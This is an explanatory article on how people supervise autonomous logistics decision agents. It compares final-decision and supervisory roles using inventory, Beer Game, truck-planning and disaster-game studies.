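# Human supervision of autonomous decision agents in logistics, and the information supervisors need

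## Logistics decision agents and the supervisor's job

A logistics decision agent is software that makes and carries out logistics decisions, such as how much stock to order or which truck takes which load, without waiting for a person. Planners have long used software that recommends orders. A decision agent also places them, so the planner's job changes from placing orders to supervising the agent. How well planners can supervise it depends a good deal on whether they can see the agent's order, the figures behind it, and any mismatch between those figures and what is now in the warehouse.

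Reordering stock is the easiest task to follow, but agents also do others. Load assignment matches waiting shipments to trucks and drivers. Routing picks a carrier and a path for each shipment, and picks again when a port closes. Exception handling deals with problems such as a container stuck in customs or a missed delivery slot. In October 2026 the American freight company C.H. Robinson introduced agents for international freight. ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026) reports that they cut quoting times from days to minutes, and the STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) covers the same launch. These are trade-press accounts of a company's own product, so they are better evidence that firms are deploying such agents than of how well the agents work.

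### One ordering cycle

Suppose a warehouse sells cases of detergent. The agent orders every Monday morning, and a shipment arrives two weeks after the order. On one particular Monday the cycle runs like this:

1. The agent reads the stock on hand: 60 cases.
2. It adds up the goods in transit: 180 cases, of which 100 should arrive this afternoon and 80 next Monday.
3. It forecasts demand: 100 cases a week.
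4. It sets a target level. Next Monday's order will not arrive for three weeks, so everything on the shelf, on the road and in today's order has to last until then. That takes 300 cases, and the agent adds 60 spare in case demand runs high, which makes 360.
5. It orders the difference: 360 − 60 − 180 = 120 cases.

The afternoon delivery brings the stock on the shelf to 160 cases. Customers buy 110 during the week, a little more than forecast. The following Monday the agent finds 50 cases on hand and 200 in transit. It raises its forecast from 100 to 105, which raises the target to 375, so it orders 125 cases. If the forecast had stayed at 100, it would have ordered 110, the same number customers bought.

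*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as five events that repeat each period: observe the stock, place an order, receive earlier shipments, meet demand, and carry leftover stock into the next period.

People tend to forget the goods in transit. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, describe this mistake in the Beer Game, a teaching simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain. Many players fail to count beer they have ordered but not yet received. A planner who made that mistake with the detergent would order 300 cases instead of 120, and would not see the consequence for two weeks. The supplier would read the order as a jump in demand. In the Beer Game, small changes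 in customer demand cause large swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

### Where the target comes from

The subtraction in step 5 is trivial. Agents differ mainly in how they arrive at the forecast and the target, and this determines what a supervisor can check.

The oldest method is a fixed optimisation rule from operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions. The rule that Baek and colleagues use is based on the mean and spread of past demand, the expected delivery time, and the ratio p/(p + h), where p is the profit on one unit and h is the cost of holding one unit for one period. With a profit of $4 and a holding cost of $1, the ratio is 0.8. The closer the ratio is to 1, the more spare stock is worth carrying. The rule also caps the size of each order. A planner can redo the calculation in a spreadsheet, but the rule assumes that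 demand will continue as before and that every shipment will arrive on the promised day.

Learned models replace part of the formula with a neural network trained on past sales. At Amazon, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, converted historical data into a simulator and trained ordering policies in it. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a later system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Its network reads such things as delivery times, coming promotions, the season and recent social-media trends. In one form of the system the network sets only the target, and the rest is the familiar subtraction:

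order = max(target − total inventory, 0)

Total inventory includes upcoming shipments. In a more constrained version, the target is a weighted sum of four past and forecast demand figures plus a constant, and the network supplies the weights. This structure helps training avoid obvious mistakes, such as placing a large order for a warehouse that is already full. It also lets a planner understand an output, such as a target of 360 cases, without understanding the network that produced it.

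By October 2025, the Alibaba system managed replenishment for every product on Tmall, the company's consumer shopping site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A planner who spent ten seconds on each combination would need about 2,800 hours to review them all.

Agents built on language models are the newest kind. They can take in text as well as numbers, and they return an order with a written reason. In one design that Baek and colleagues tested, the model receives the current stock, the demand history, the fixed rule's recommendation and its own notes from earlier periods, which might record that shipments are taking three periods instead of the promised one. It can follow the recommendation or depart from it. Such a model can use the fact that swimwear sells in summer, or infer that a shipment will never arrive, without anyone writing a formula for either.

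The drawback is that the same stock position can produce different orders on different runs, as Long and colleagues stress. An odd order one week then changes the stock that every later order starts from. One remedy is a guardrail, a fixed limit on what the agent may do. Long and colleagues gave each agent a budget that its orders could not exceed, which helps limit the oversized orders that tend to follow a stockout.

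### The same order under two roles

A person can have one of two roles in handling that order for 120 cases. In the final-decision role, also called in-the-loop, the agent recommends and nothing happens until the person decides. In the supervisory role, or on-the-loop, the agent decides, while the person sets goals, watches, and steps in when needed. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), makes the same distinction between validating an action before it happens and monitoring with the power to intervene.

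In the final-decision role, the planner sees a recommended order of 120 cases on Monday morning, along with the figures behind it. The planner knows that a supermarket customer is about to run a promotion, so they change the number to 170 and confirm. This change is an override, which means that a person alters or reverses what the system decided or recommended. If the planner is off sick and nobody covers, no order goes out and no delivery arrives two weeks later.

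Under the supervisory role, the agent sends the order for 120 cases at six in the morning. Suppose the supplier accepts changes until noon. The supervisor then has six hours to notice this order among all the others sent at six, connect it with the promotion, and add the extra 50 cases. Telling the agent about the promotion the week before would have been easier. If the supervisor is off sick, the order goes out anyway, which would be harmless in most weeks but this week leaves the warehouse 50 cases short. A lapse of attention under this role therefore lets an uncorrected decision through, whereas under the other role it stops the work.

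Baek and colleagues tested both arrangements in a classroom inventory game. In one mode, participants read the agent's recommendation and reasoning, then entered the order themselves. In another, the agent ordered on its own, and participants could give it written guidance every four periods. Participants earned more on average when they made the final decision.

### What the supervisor does

*Automation*, an overview by the MIT engineer Sheridan, splits the supervision of automatic systems into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. In the detergent warehouse, planning means deciding how often the firm can tolerate an empty shelf. Programming means turning that decision into settings, such as a spare stock of 60 cases or a maximum order of 250. The supervisor then monitors the orders as they go out. When an order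 looks wrong, the supervisor has to diagnose the cause before intervening, because an order that is too large may come from a bad forecast, a miscounted shelf or a delivery that nobody booked in, and each needs a different correction. Afterwards, the supervisor changes the settings to prevent the same fault from recurring.

Much of this work is unfamiliar to people whose skill was placing orders. In *Logistics Innovation and Social Sustainability* (2019), Klumpp and Zijm describe logistics workers shifting from a "primary executive to a supervisory role". They trace this shift through three steps in driving. First, a navigation system suggests a street and the driver chooses. Then cruise control sets the speed by itself. Finally, the truck drives itself for long stretches while the driver monitors it. At that point the driver's value lies less in know-how than in what they call "know-when",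 the ability to recognise when to overrule the machine.

Overruling an automated truck too often or too rarely costs money. Klumpp and Zijm point out that a driver who does it too often adds kilometres, fuel and hours, while one who never does may let the truck take a route that is impassable in winter. Some workers refuse the new arrangement altogether. At a workshop with ten employees of a large German food retailer, participants reported that the firm had withdrawn new transport-management software because staff rejected it. The paper draws on that workshop, twelve interviews with logistics managers and two cases from public sources. It describes how jobs are changing and some ways the change can go wrong, but does not count how many jobs have changed.

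### Situational awareness

A supervisor needs situational awareness to know when to step in. The usual definition, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

If the 100 cases due on the first Monday afternoon never arrive, a supervisor with the first level of awareness sees that the delivery is missing and that the day's sales have reduced the shelf stock from 60 cases to 40 by closing time. At the second level, the supervisor understands that the agent still counts the missing cases as goods in transit and so will not reorder them. At the third level, the supervisor foresees that the remaining 40 cases, selling at 20 a working day, will be gone by Wednesday evening, and that next Monday's 80 cases will not last that week either. The supervisor also expects every order to start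 from a total that is 100 cases too high until someone corrects the record.

Awareness can fail at the first level. If a dashboard still lists the missing 100 cases as in transit, the supervisor sees a wrong figure and no sign of a fault. The agent may not catch the fault either, since the fixed rule in the study by Baek and colleagues cannot detect a lost order. A planner who ordered detergent by hand every week might well have been expecting that truck, while someone who only watches the agent may not be. This is one form of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who no longer do a task themselves become less able to notice a fault and take over.

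### Measuring efficiency

The argument for using a decision agent usually starts with efficiency, meaning lower cost, higher profit, better service or less labour than people achieve without it. Researchers measure these gains in different ways, and their choice of measure affects what a comparison can show.

Long and colleagues measure performance by total cost across the supply chain, which is the cost of holding stock plus a penalty for delayed orders. They also argue that a low average is not enough if an occasional run goes badly. Baek and colleagues measure profit, the margin on each unit sold minus the cost of holding unsold units. With a margin of $4 and a holding cost of $1 per unit, the first detergent week earns 110 × $4 − 50 × $1 = $390. To compare products of different sizes, they divide this profit by what the seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. Here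 that is $440, which gives a score of 0.89. No real policy can be expected to reach 1, because that would require perfect knowledge of demand.

Both measures require a cost for running out of stock, which firms often lack because a customer who finds the shelf empty may leave no record of what they wanted. Xie and colleagues explain that Alibaba therefore evaluates its system by stockout rate and turnover time. The stockout rate is the share of days on which demand uses up the stock. Turnover time is the average stock at the end of the day divided by average daily sales, so a warehouse that holds 100 cases on a typical evening and sells 20 a day has a turnover time of five days. A manager has to read the two together, because holding more stock reduces stockouts but increases turnover time.

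None of these measures includes the supervisor's time. If an agent orders slightly better than a planner but a planner has to check it all day, any of them would show a gain, even though the firm could lose money.

Writers disagree about the supervisor's role. Some favour supervised autonomy, in which the agent decides while a person watches, because approving every order by hand gives up the speed and scale that justify using an agent. Others would leave the final decision to a person, who often knows things missing from the data and can stop a bad order before it goes out. More sceptical writers reply that naming a supervisor does not provide oversight unless that person can understand the agent's decisions, judge them in time and change them.

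## The case for letting the agent decide under supervision

Supporters of the supervisory role usually begin with the volume of decisions. C.H. Robinson manages 37 million shipments a year, according to its chief executive (Bozeman, 2026, *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*). If each shipment needed one decision and a person took one minute to approve it, the approvals would take about 617,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 300 people. Many shipments need more than one decision, because carriers cancel and ports close. A firm that wants a person to approve every decision must pay for those hours or let decisions wait.

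In most firms, decisions wait for planners to review them. Supply Chain Management Review's *From human in the loop to human on the loop* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which planners run their software every week, month or quarter, review the output, interpret the exceptions, share them with other departments and then decide what to do. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, say agents can cut the time between detecting a disruption and acting on it from days to minutes. They give no data for this, and Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software. Still, a delay can spoil a good decision. If an agent finds at nine o'clock that a truck in the next town could collect a stranded load, and the dispatcher doesn't reach the proposal until twenty to ten, the truck may have left.

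Agents can also work in finer detail than people. Every extra trip multiplies the number of possible truck plans, so people rely on shortcuts. *Eindrapport Talking Trucks* (van Ommeren, van Kempen and van Meijeren, 2022), the final report of a project at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compares software with planners at the Dutch container carrier Van Berkel Logistics. It reports that planners who need to change the plan during the day use a rule close to "earliest deadline first", because they have no time to work through the alternatives.

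The last part of the argument is that a planner's knowledge is most useful when the agent can reuse it. Moving one late delivery fixes only that delivery, but telling the agent that the customer accepts goods at any time of day improves every later plan that includes the customer. On this view, people should set the rules and handle the cases that the rules do not fit, although one person can watch only a limited number of agents.

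### Agents against students in the Beer Game

The Beer Game experiments of Long and colleagues are the most direct test of agents deciding on their own. Each week the four players, from retailer to factory, decide how many cases to order. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. According to the retailer's instructions, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods arrive two weeks after they ship. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The players all aim to keep the chain's total cost low. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that, and this one increase is enough to cause the bullwhip effect.

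Long and colleagues put a language model in each of the four seats and compared the results with those of 12 teams from Georgia Tech, made up of more than 100 students. They dropped one team, whose costs had reached $208,920. The other eleven averaged $3,207 in costs over a 20-week game. Long and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced managers did about as well as students at this game.

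They then tried different models, a fixed budget as a guardrail, and an "orchestrator", an extra agent that sees the whole chain and passes on selected data without making decisions. They also reworded the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. The table gives the average cost of a 20-week game in dollars.

| Model | No changes | Current customer demand shared | Budget limit | Demand and budget | Reworded goal |
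|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 | 1,758 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 | 1,236 |

The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4o mini, an older model, incurred more than twice the students' costs, while its successor GPT-5 mini beat the students without any help. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 could not do the job, breaking basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues on the same experiments, reports that the newer models often ordered up to a target stock level, using the same subtraction as the detergent warehouse. Older models often gave no coherent reason for their orders.

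The budget and sharing the current week's customer demand each helped every model. When the orchestrator added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, costs fell by 69% for GPT-4o mini, but the stronger models did worse than with the current week's figure alone. Data on stock and goods in transit, which usually help people, did little for the agents and often made the swings larger.

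Rewording the goal cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. Long and colleagues' detailed results suggest that it also mattered for the stronger models, although they call that effect negligible. Costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen-3 4B, and fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. Supervisors who set goals in words would therefore benefit from testing a new wording before relying on it.

The best configuration, Qwen-3 4B with shared demand and a budget, cost an average of $652 per game, 80% less than the student average. A few disastrous games raised the student average, which makes the saving look larger. The eleven teams' costs ranged from $696 to $8,785, and the saving is 62% against the middle team, which spent $1,735. Still, the agents' average cost was slightly lower than the best student team's. There is also some doubt about which model achieved this, because the detailed results list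 these runs under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older and smaller model than the one named in the text.

### Rare, costly runs

An obvious objection is that a firm gets only one game, which may go badly whatever the average of 30 games. In 25-week games with no guardrail or shared data, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. Llama 4 Maverick averaged $4,026, with a worst run of $8,912. Qwen-3 4B was steadier, averaging $1,585 with a worst run of $2,847. Customer demand, instructions and rules were the same in every run.

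Long and colleagues call this problem "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect can be seen within a single game, but to measure agent bullwhip, the researchers replay the same game many times and compare the orders that one firm places in the same week of each replay. Agent bullwhip occurs when the spread of those orders grows from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next within a firm.

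Differences between runs spread up the supply chain and into later weeks. Suppose the retailer, in exactly the same position, orders 8 cases in one run and 11 in another. In the second run, the wholesaler sees a jump in demand and might order 15. The distributor then sees a bigger jump and orders even more. The retailer's three extra cases arrive some weeks later, so its later orders start from a different stock level. In 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed a great deal, and the differences grew over the weeks. The same pattern appeared when Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 cases a week, so changes in customer demand could not have caused it.

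They also worked out how fast such noise can grow in a simplified chain. Every firm multiplies its demand forecast by θ to get a target, and orders the difference between the target and its total inventory. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the forecast moves towards the latest order. The agent's inconsistency enters as a random error in the target, with variance σ². If all firms use the same settings, the variance that this error causes in the orders of the k-th firm is at least

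2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

The 2 at the front is there because an error of one case in the target adds a case to this week's order and removes one from the next. The detergent warehouse aims to cover three weeks of demand, so θ is 3. It moved its forecast halfway towards the latest sales, so λ is 0.5, and Γ is therefore 7. In a chain of four such firms, each with a typical error of one case, the retailer's orders would typically be off by about 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 28. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how a real chain would behave, because the simplified chain allows negative orders and assumes fixed delivery times.

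The simplest remedy would be to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and the orders varied about as much as before. They attribute this to the model's lack of a stable ordering rule. It overreacts to shortages or fails to account for goods in transit, and asking again tends to produce the same mistakes.

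Guardrails worked better. With spending capped at twice total customer demand, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 22% and the cost of its worst run fell by 45%. The standard deviation of its costs fell from 26% of the mean to 12%. But the experimenters knew total demand when they chose the cap, whereas a firm has to guess it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection, while a tight one can block a large order the firm needs.

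Training helped most. The researchers simulated groups of games with random demand and compared the costs that followed each order with those that followed the same player's orders in the same week of the other games. They then adjusted the model to make the cheaper choices more likely. One model learned from all four seats. After training, the average cost was $952 and the worst of 30 runs cost $1,353, less than the untrained model's average. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each seat, using only that seat's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a serious limitation in practice, because the links of a real supply chain are often separate companies that do not share their costs with each other.

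So the objection holds for off-the-shelf models but is much weaker for models with suitable limits or training. The students varied even more than the agents, which a defender might cite, but the student figures compare different teams. A firm can learn which of its planners are good, while it cannot tell in advance which run of the same agent will be bad.

The experiments also had no supervisor who could have watched the orders and stopped the $8,644 game in week ten. They support the claim that agents can decide well within limits, but the part of the case about supervision needs other evidence, such as the work of Cummings and colleagues on people who guide automated planners.

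### Trucks that plan their own day

TNO's Talking Trucks project is closer to everyday logistics. In the working arrangement that van Ommeren and colleagues propose, software agents choose the trips for each truck, while the planner sets the rules, such as the delivery window for each customer, then monitors the fleet and adjusts the plan when necessary. The drivers remain human. There is no central scheduler, and the plan comes out of a negotiation:

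1. The planner activates an agent for each truck and enters its driver's working hours, its home depot and the type of truck. The planner also enters the orders.
2. Each agent discards the orders that its truck cannot carry out, such as those outside the driver's hours.
3. It then builds possible routes for the day and ranks them. It prefers routes with plenty of loaded driving and little waiting.
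4. The agents exchange their preferred routes. If two of them want the same order, they compare what each would lose by giving it up, and the truck with most to lose keeps its route. The others plan again with the orders that remain.

Splitting the problem this way keeps the calculation manageable even when each truck is different. It could also let a firm coordinate with a partner without sharing all its data.

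The project tested the method on three days in autumn 2021, using Van Berkel's regional trips from its terminal in Oss. Each day had eight or nine trucks and 37 to 41 orders. *Talking Trucks* (Pingen, van Ommeren and colleagues) compared the resulting plans with those of Van Berkel's planners, the carrier's existing scheduling software, a neural network trained by trial and error, and some simple rules.

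The truck agents planned every order on time. The human planners had about two late orders a day, or 5%, and on the third day their late orders were an hour and three quarters behind on average. On the second day the agents also used one truck fewer than any other method. The carrier's existing software avoided lateness by leaving out orders it could not fit in, including 17% of all orders on the third day. The neural network did slightly worse on lateness than the rule of always taking the order with the earliest deadline. The truck agents made a plan in seconds, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for the human planners.

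These are good results, but the comparison favours the agents in several ways. The agents' method never plans a late order, so a perfect punctuality score mostly shows that it could fit every order into the plan. After each trial, the researchers reviewed the plan with the planners, corrected the data and tuned the method. They then ran the final version on the same three days to produce the published figures. According to Pingen and colleagues, the carrier's experts calculated the planners' lateness from what actually happened, while the agents' figures rest on estimated driving times, as their plans were never driven.

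This last point matters because, by the planners' own estimate, 80% of the plan changes after each truck's first trip. Planners give the initial plan limited attention and do much of their work during the day. The project did not test that work in the field, but van Ommeren and colleagues give a simulated example in which one truck runs 30 minutes late, putting four trips at risk. The agents reshuffle all the remaining trips and bring in a spare truck, and only the trip already on the road arrives late. But the reshuffle might reassign the only driver who carries a customer's gate pass. The planner can prevent this by locking that customer's trips to the driver's truck beforehand.

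The planners knew many such details. The order data gave customers a window of 15 minutes either side of the agreed time, but the planners knew that some would accept a delivery any time between seven in the morning and five in the afternoon. Once the researchers had entered this, the agents could move flexible orders out of the morning peak. Planners also know which driver is willing to work an extra hour today. The single correction to the delivery windows improved the whole plan, which supports the idea that people do most good by setting the rules. The agents' results therefore depended on people who still knew the customers and drivers from planning the trips themselves.

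The trials did not show whether planners would make good supervisors. The planner's dashboard had buttons to accept or reject a plan, which is closer to the final-decision role. Van Ommeren and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied how planners experience working with the software. Van Berkel's managers hoped the same number of planners could handle more work. Planners at other Dutch carriers expected their job to become that of a "system operator" who oversees the software and deals with exceptions.

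### What firms have handed over

By 2026 some firms had gone well beyond trials, and Alibaba's replenishment system is probably the clearest example. Most companies are much further behind. According to *AI's New Mandate in Supply Chains*, by the consultancy BCG, under 25% of companies use AI maturely and at scale in their supply chains, and only about 30% report measurable value from it in planning. BCG recommends that firms work towards a model in which agents balance revenue, cost and service while people manage the exceptions.

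Much of what outsiders know about individual deployments comes from the companies themselves. *The agentic supply chain*, by the consultancy Deloitte, reports that C.H. Robinson's fleet of more than 30 agents processed over three million shipment tasks in 2025 and raised productivity by 30%. These are company claims, and the task count does not show how many tasks the agents completed without human approval. Deloitte also reports that Walmart uses autonomous agents in inventory management, supplier negotiation and logistics.

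Bozeman says that C.H. Robinson's AI takes over repetitive operational tasks and leaves people to manage customer relationships and make the judgements needed when tariffs change or a port closes. In the harder cases, people decide after the AI makes a recommendation. Bozeman says staff know, for example, what a two-hour delay to a critical shipment means for a patient waiting for care. The article is a chief executive's opinion piece and describes the division of work only in general terms.

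In an interview reported in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* (Wilson, 2026), the chief executive of the software company Blue Yonder said that users are "no longer clicking" and instead give agents their objectives and guardrails. The article says that such agents are moving from pilots into production, but it is part of an interview series about Blue Yonder and gives the company's view. Some of the company's products leave more to people than this suggests. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Supply Planning Into a Continuous, Autonomous System* describes a Blue Yonder inventory agent that finds a mismatch between supply and demand, identifies the cause and proposes a correction within minutes. If the agent only proposes the correction, somebody still has to approve it.

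Gieger and Metzger suggest a gradual transition. At first, people check the agent's proposals, and the firm records their decisions, including previously unwritten knowledge. As the agent becomes more accurate, the firm lets it do more alone, while people continue to validate critical decisions. They also warn that a badly governed agent makes mistakes faster and on a larger scale, and that agents at different companies, working from similar data, could all turn to the same supplier or carrier at once. A supervisor at one of those companies might see nothing wrong with the order placed by that company's agent.

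## The case for leaving the final decision with a person

Planners often know things that no system records. Suppose a broken forklift is blocking dock 3, and the planner has just promised a supermarket buyer on the phone that Thursday's pallets will arrive before noon. Without this information, an agent may book the truck into dock 3 at eleven. When the truck cannot unload, the agent may move the delivery to Friday, which could be the cheapest option based on its data but would break the promise to the buyer. A planner who had to approve the booking would have picked another dock.

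Supporters of the supervisory role would reply that the planner should have told the agent beforehand, as Van Berkel's planners did with their customers' delivery windows. That works well for facts that stay true for months, but the forklift will be gone in two hours, and the planner may not think to mention it until a plan that uses dock 3 appears on the screen. On this view, planners remember much of what they know only when they see a particular decision, so someone has to look at the decision before it takes effect.

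Staff scheduling in retail provides some evidence for leaving the final decision with a person. Large retailers use software to draw up schedules, and store managers often override it, according to the vision statement *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*. Studies of large-scale scheduling data link these overrides to higher labour productivity. Managers know about local conditions and what each employee can do, information the software often lacks, particularly about new employees. Many of their final schedules also depart from the availability recorded in the system, and a manager may well know that someone listed as unavailable on Saturdays would gladly work a particular one. The overrides may not have caused the higher productivity, since good managers may both run more productive stores and change more schedules.

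In a crisis, planners probably have even more information that the software lacks. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* describes automated forecasting, replenishment and routing as reliable in steady conditions but brittle in unexpected ones, and uses the COVID-19 pandemic as its example. A model trained on ordinary years can amplify an error when conditions fall outside its training data.

Deciding also keeps people engaged. A planner who must confirm the day's loads has to look at them, whereas one who only watches may stop paying attention and, over the years, lose the skill. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), a paper on air traffic control, cites research in which keeping operators engaged improved failure detection, situational awareness and job satisfaction. If the planner's attention lapses, the order waits, as the detergent order did when the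 planner was off sick.

### Control and oversight

Improving an agent does not by itself determine who should make the final decision. Boute and Van Mieghem's framework for auditing company operations separates levels of digitization, automation and intelligence. Digital technology may replace manual work or help people do it better. A firm can therefore buy an excellent forecasting model without letting it place orders. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* cites Boute and Van Mieghem when it predicts that learned agents will take over stable, repetitive replenishment, while planners keep responsibility for oversight, exceptions and strategic trade-offs.

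The person may keep control or only oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites older definitions that describe control as the capacity to start, limit or stop an action, and oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it directly. Control therefore requires both observation and a means of acting, while oversight may or may not lead to a later intervention.

Firms may call people supervisors whether they have control over an agent's orders or only oversight of them. A planner who confirms each detergent order has control, because no order exists until the planner confirms it. Someone who can amend the order until noon also has some control, provided the change reaches the supplier. A manager who reads a report of last week's orders has only oversight.

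Many arrangements lie between the extremes, and MIT CTL's *AI's supporting role in supply chains* quotes the center's director, Yossi Sheffi, on some of them. At one end, a person must carry out at least one essential step every time. In another, the machine handles routine work and alerts a person to anything unusual. In a more advanced version, the person watches a dashboard and steps in only after an alert. The case for leaving the final decision with a person supports the first arrangement, at least where a mistake would be expensive.

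### Two trials of a disaster game

Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues tried both roles with the same kind of planning agent in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*. They used AtomicOrchid, a disaster-response game played on foot with phones on a university campus. In the game, an explosion has released a radioactive cloud that spreads and drifts, and a player who absorbs too much radiation "dies". Field players try to bring targets, such as casualties or drums of fuel, to a safe zone before the cloud arrives. Each target needs two players with the right roles. Fuel, for example, needs a soldier and a transporter. Coordinators at a nearby headquarters can see the whole cloud on a map, while field players see only the radiation level where they stand.

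The planning agent decides which pair should fetch which target, using everyone's position and health and a forecast of the cloud. The job resembles dispatching trucks with too few drivers and a changing deadline.

In the on-the-loop trial, the agent sent assignments straight to the players' phones. It made a new plan whenever a pair delivered a target or somebody rejected a task. Headquarters could display the assignments but had no button for changing them. To intervene, the coordinators had to type into a chat channel that everybody shared.

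The agent repeatedly split up teams. Its plans kept walking distances short but did not account for how people behave once they have started working together. Players followed 21 of the 23 assignments that kept a pair together. They complied half the time when an assignment required new teams after a finished task, and 22% of the time when it interrupted a task. They followed only one of the 17 assignments that matched somebody with a distant partner. One player hesitated, then set off to find her new partner, but by the time they met two minutes later, the agent had given the partner another task.

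Rejections made matters worse because each one led the agent to replan for everybody, so players elsewhere on the campus saw their tasks change for no visible reason. The coordinators could do little about this. Field players carried out only 5 of the coordinators' 16 instructions about tasks, and the coordinators said afterwards that they had felt they were supporting the agent rather than controlling it.

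For the in-the-loop trial, Fischer and colleagues gave headquarters the final decision. The agent planned only when a coordinator asked, and nothing reached the field until the coordinator confirmed it. The coordinator could drag a different target onto a team, or tick a box that kept an existing assignment when the agent replanned. If a field player rejected a task, headquarters decided what to do.

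Coordinators approved 34 of the agent's 45 proposals unchanged. One of their corrections shows what a person can add. Two players were walking towards a target, but they had not both pressed "accept" on their phones, so the agent treated them as free and proposed to send them elsewhere. The coordinator saw from the map where they were heading, ticked "keep" and asked for a new plan. The players carried on without knowing that the agent had proposed to redirect them. A dispatcher does much the same when they see that a driver has set off but forgotten to update the app.

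Confirming a plan could be quick. In one exchange, a team's next assignment was ready 18 seconds after it dropped off a target, and the coordinator spent about two of those seconds checking the proposal. A similar exchange in the earlier trial took 7 seconds. The two coordinators had already settled on the same target while the team was still walking, which suggests that having to decide kept them thinking ahead.

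Having the final decision also let people do harm. At the start of one session, a coordinator called the agent's plan "stupid" and replaced three of its targets with ones close to the cloud, reasoning that the far ones should come first. Headquarters later cancelled two of those assignments, two players died in the attempt, and only one of the three targets reached safety. At other times, coordinators approved proposals without discussion and let through the needless team changes they were there to catch. Fischer and colleagues connect this with automation bias, which means accepting a system's output without enough checking because the system produced it.

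| | On-the-loop trial | In-the-loop trial |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Assignments accepted | 24 | 30 |
| Assignments completed | 21 | 28 |
| Share of all targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

Fischer and colleagues prefer the in-the-loop arrangement for situations with unforeseen events. A planning algorithm uses a simplified model of the world and the people in it, so some of its plans will fail for reasons the model leaves out. A person who sees a plan before it takes effect has a chance to fix it. The completion rate also supports this arrangement, rising from about 40% of assignments to 70%.

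However, the share of targets rescued did not rise. Players in the on-the-loop trial completed eight tasks that they had never formally accepted, two of them without any instruction from the agent. The in-the-loop rate also excludes proposals that headquarters discarded. It would be 56% (28 of 50) if it counted every assignment drawn up by the agent or the coordinators. In freight terms, giving a person the final decision led to fewer aborted trips but about the same proportion of deliveries.

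The comparison is also uneven because the in-the-loop decision-makers had much more control than the on-the-loop coordinators, who had oversight but could intervene only by sending chat messages. The in-the-loop trial also used different people, gave headquarters a new planning screen, and showed each task on the players' phone maps. There were only two sessions of each kind. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may confound the comparison and warn against generalising too far. A supervisor with a working "keep" button might have prevented many of the interruptions without approving every assignment, but neither trial tested that.

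### Overrides in working firms

Participants in Baek and colleagues' classroom game earned more when they had the final say, but a firm needs to know whether its own staff's changes make money. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) summarises several field studies of this question.

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's 2020 field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants could change the recommendations of a data-driven tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, they did so 71.24% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.77% on average. But overrides raised profitability for newer products, whose sales were growing, and lowered it for older products, whose sales were declining. This is probably because the tool had little sales history for the newer products, so the merchants' knowledge added more than it did for older products, for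 which the tool had plenty of data.

Fildes and colleagues (2009) found that human adjustments to demand forecasts had mixed effects on accuracy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the effect depended on the company and on the size and direction of the change. A small adjustment may also leave the order unchanged. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* gives the example of two forecasts, 63.5 units and 65.3 units, for a product that ships in cases of 24. Both round to three cases, so a planner who spends five minutes moving the forecast from one to the other doesn't change the order, even if the second forecast is more accurate. Doubling the forecast because a promotion is coming does change the order, for better or worse.

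Sun and colleagues (2022) studied overrides in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. The algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress. Workers could see and feel which items would, so some of them packed orders into smaller boxes than recommended. Others switched to larger boxes, and Sun and colleagues suspected that they did this to save packing effort, even though it increased time and cost. A count of overrides would not distinguish between the two groups, although only the first added knowledge that helped the firm.

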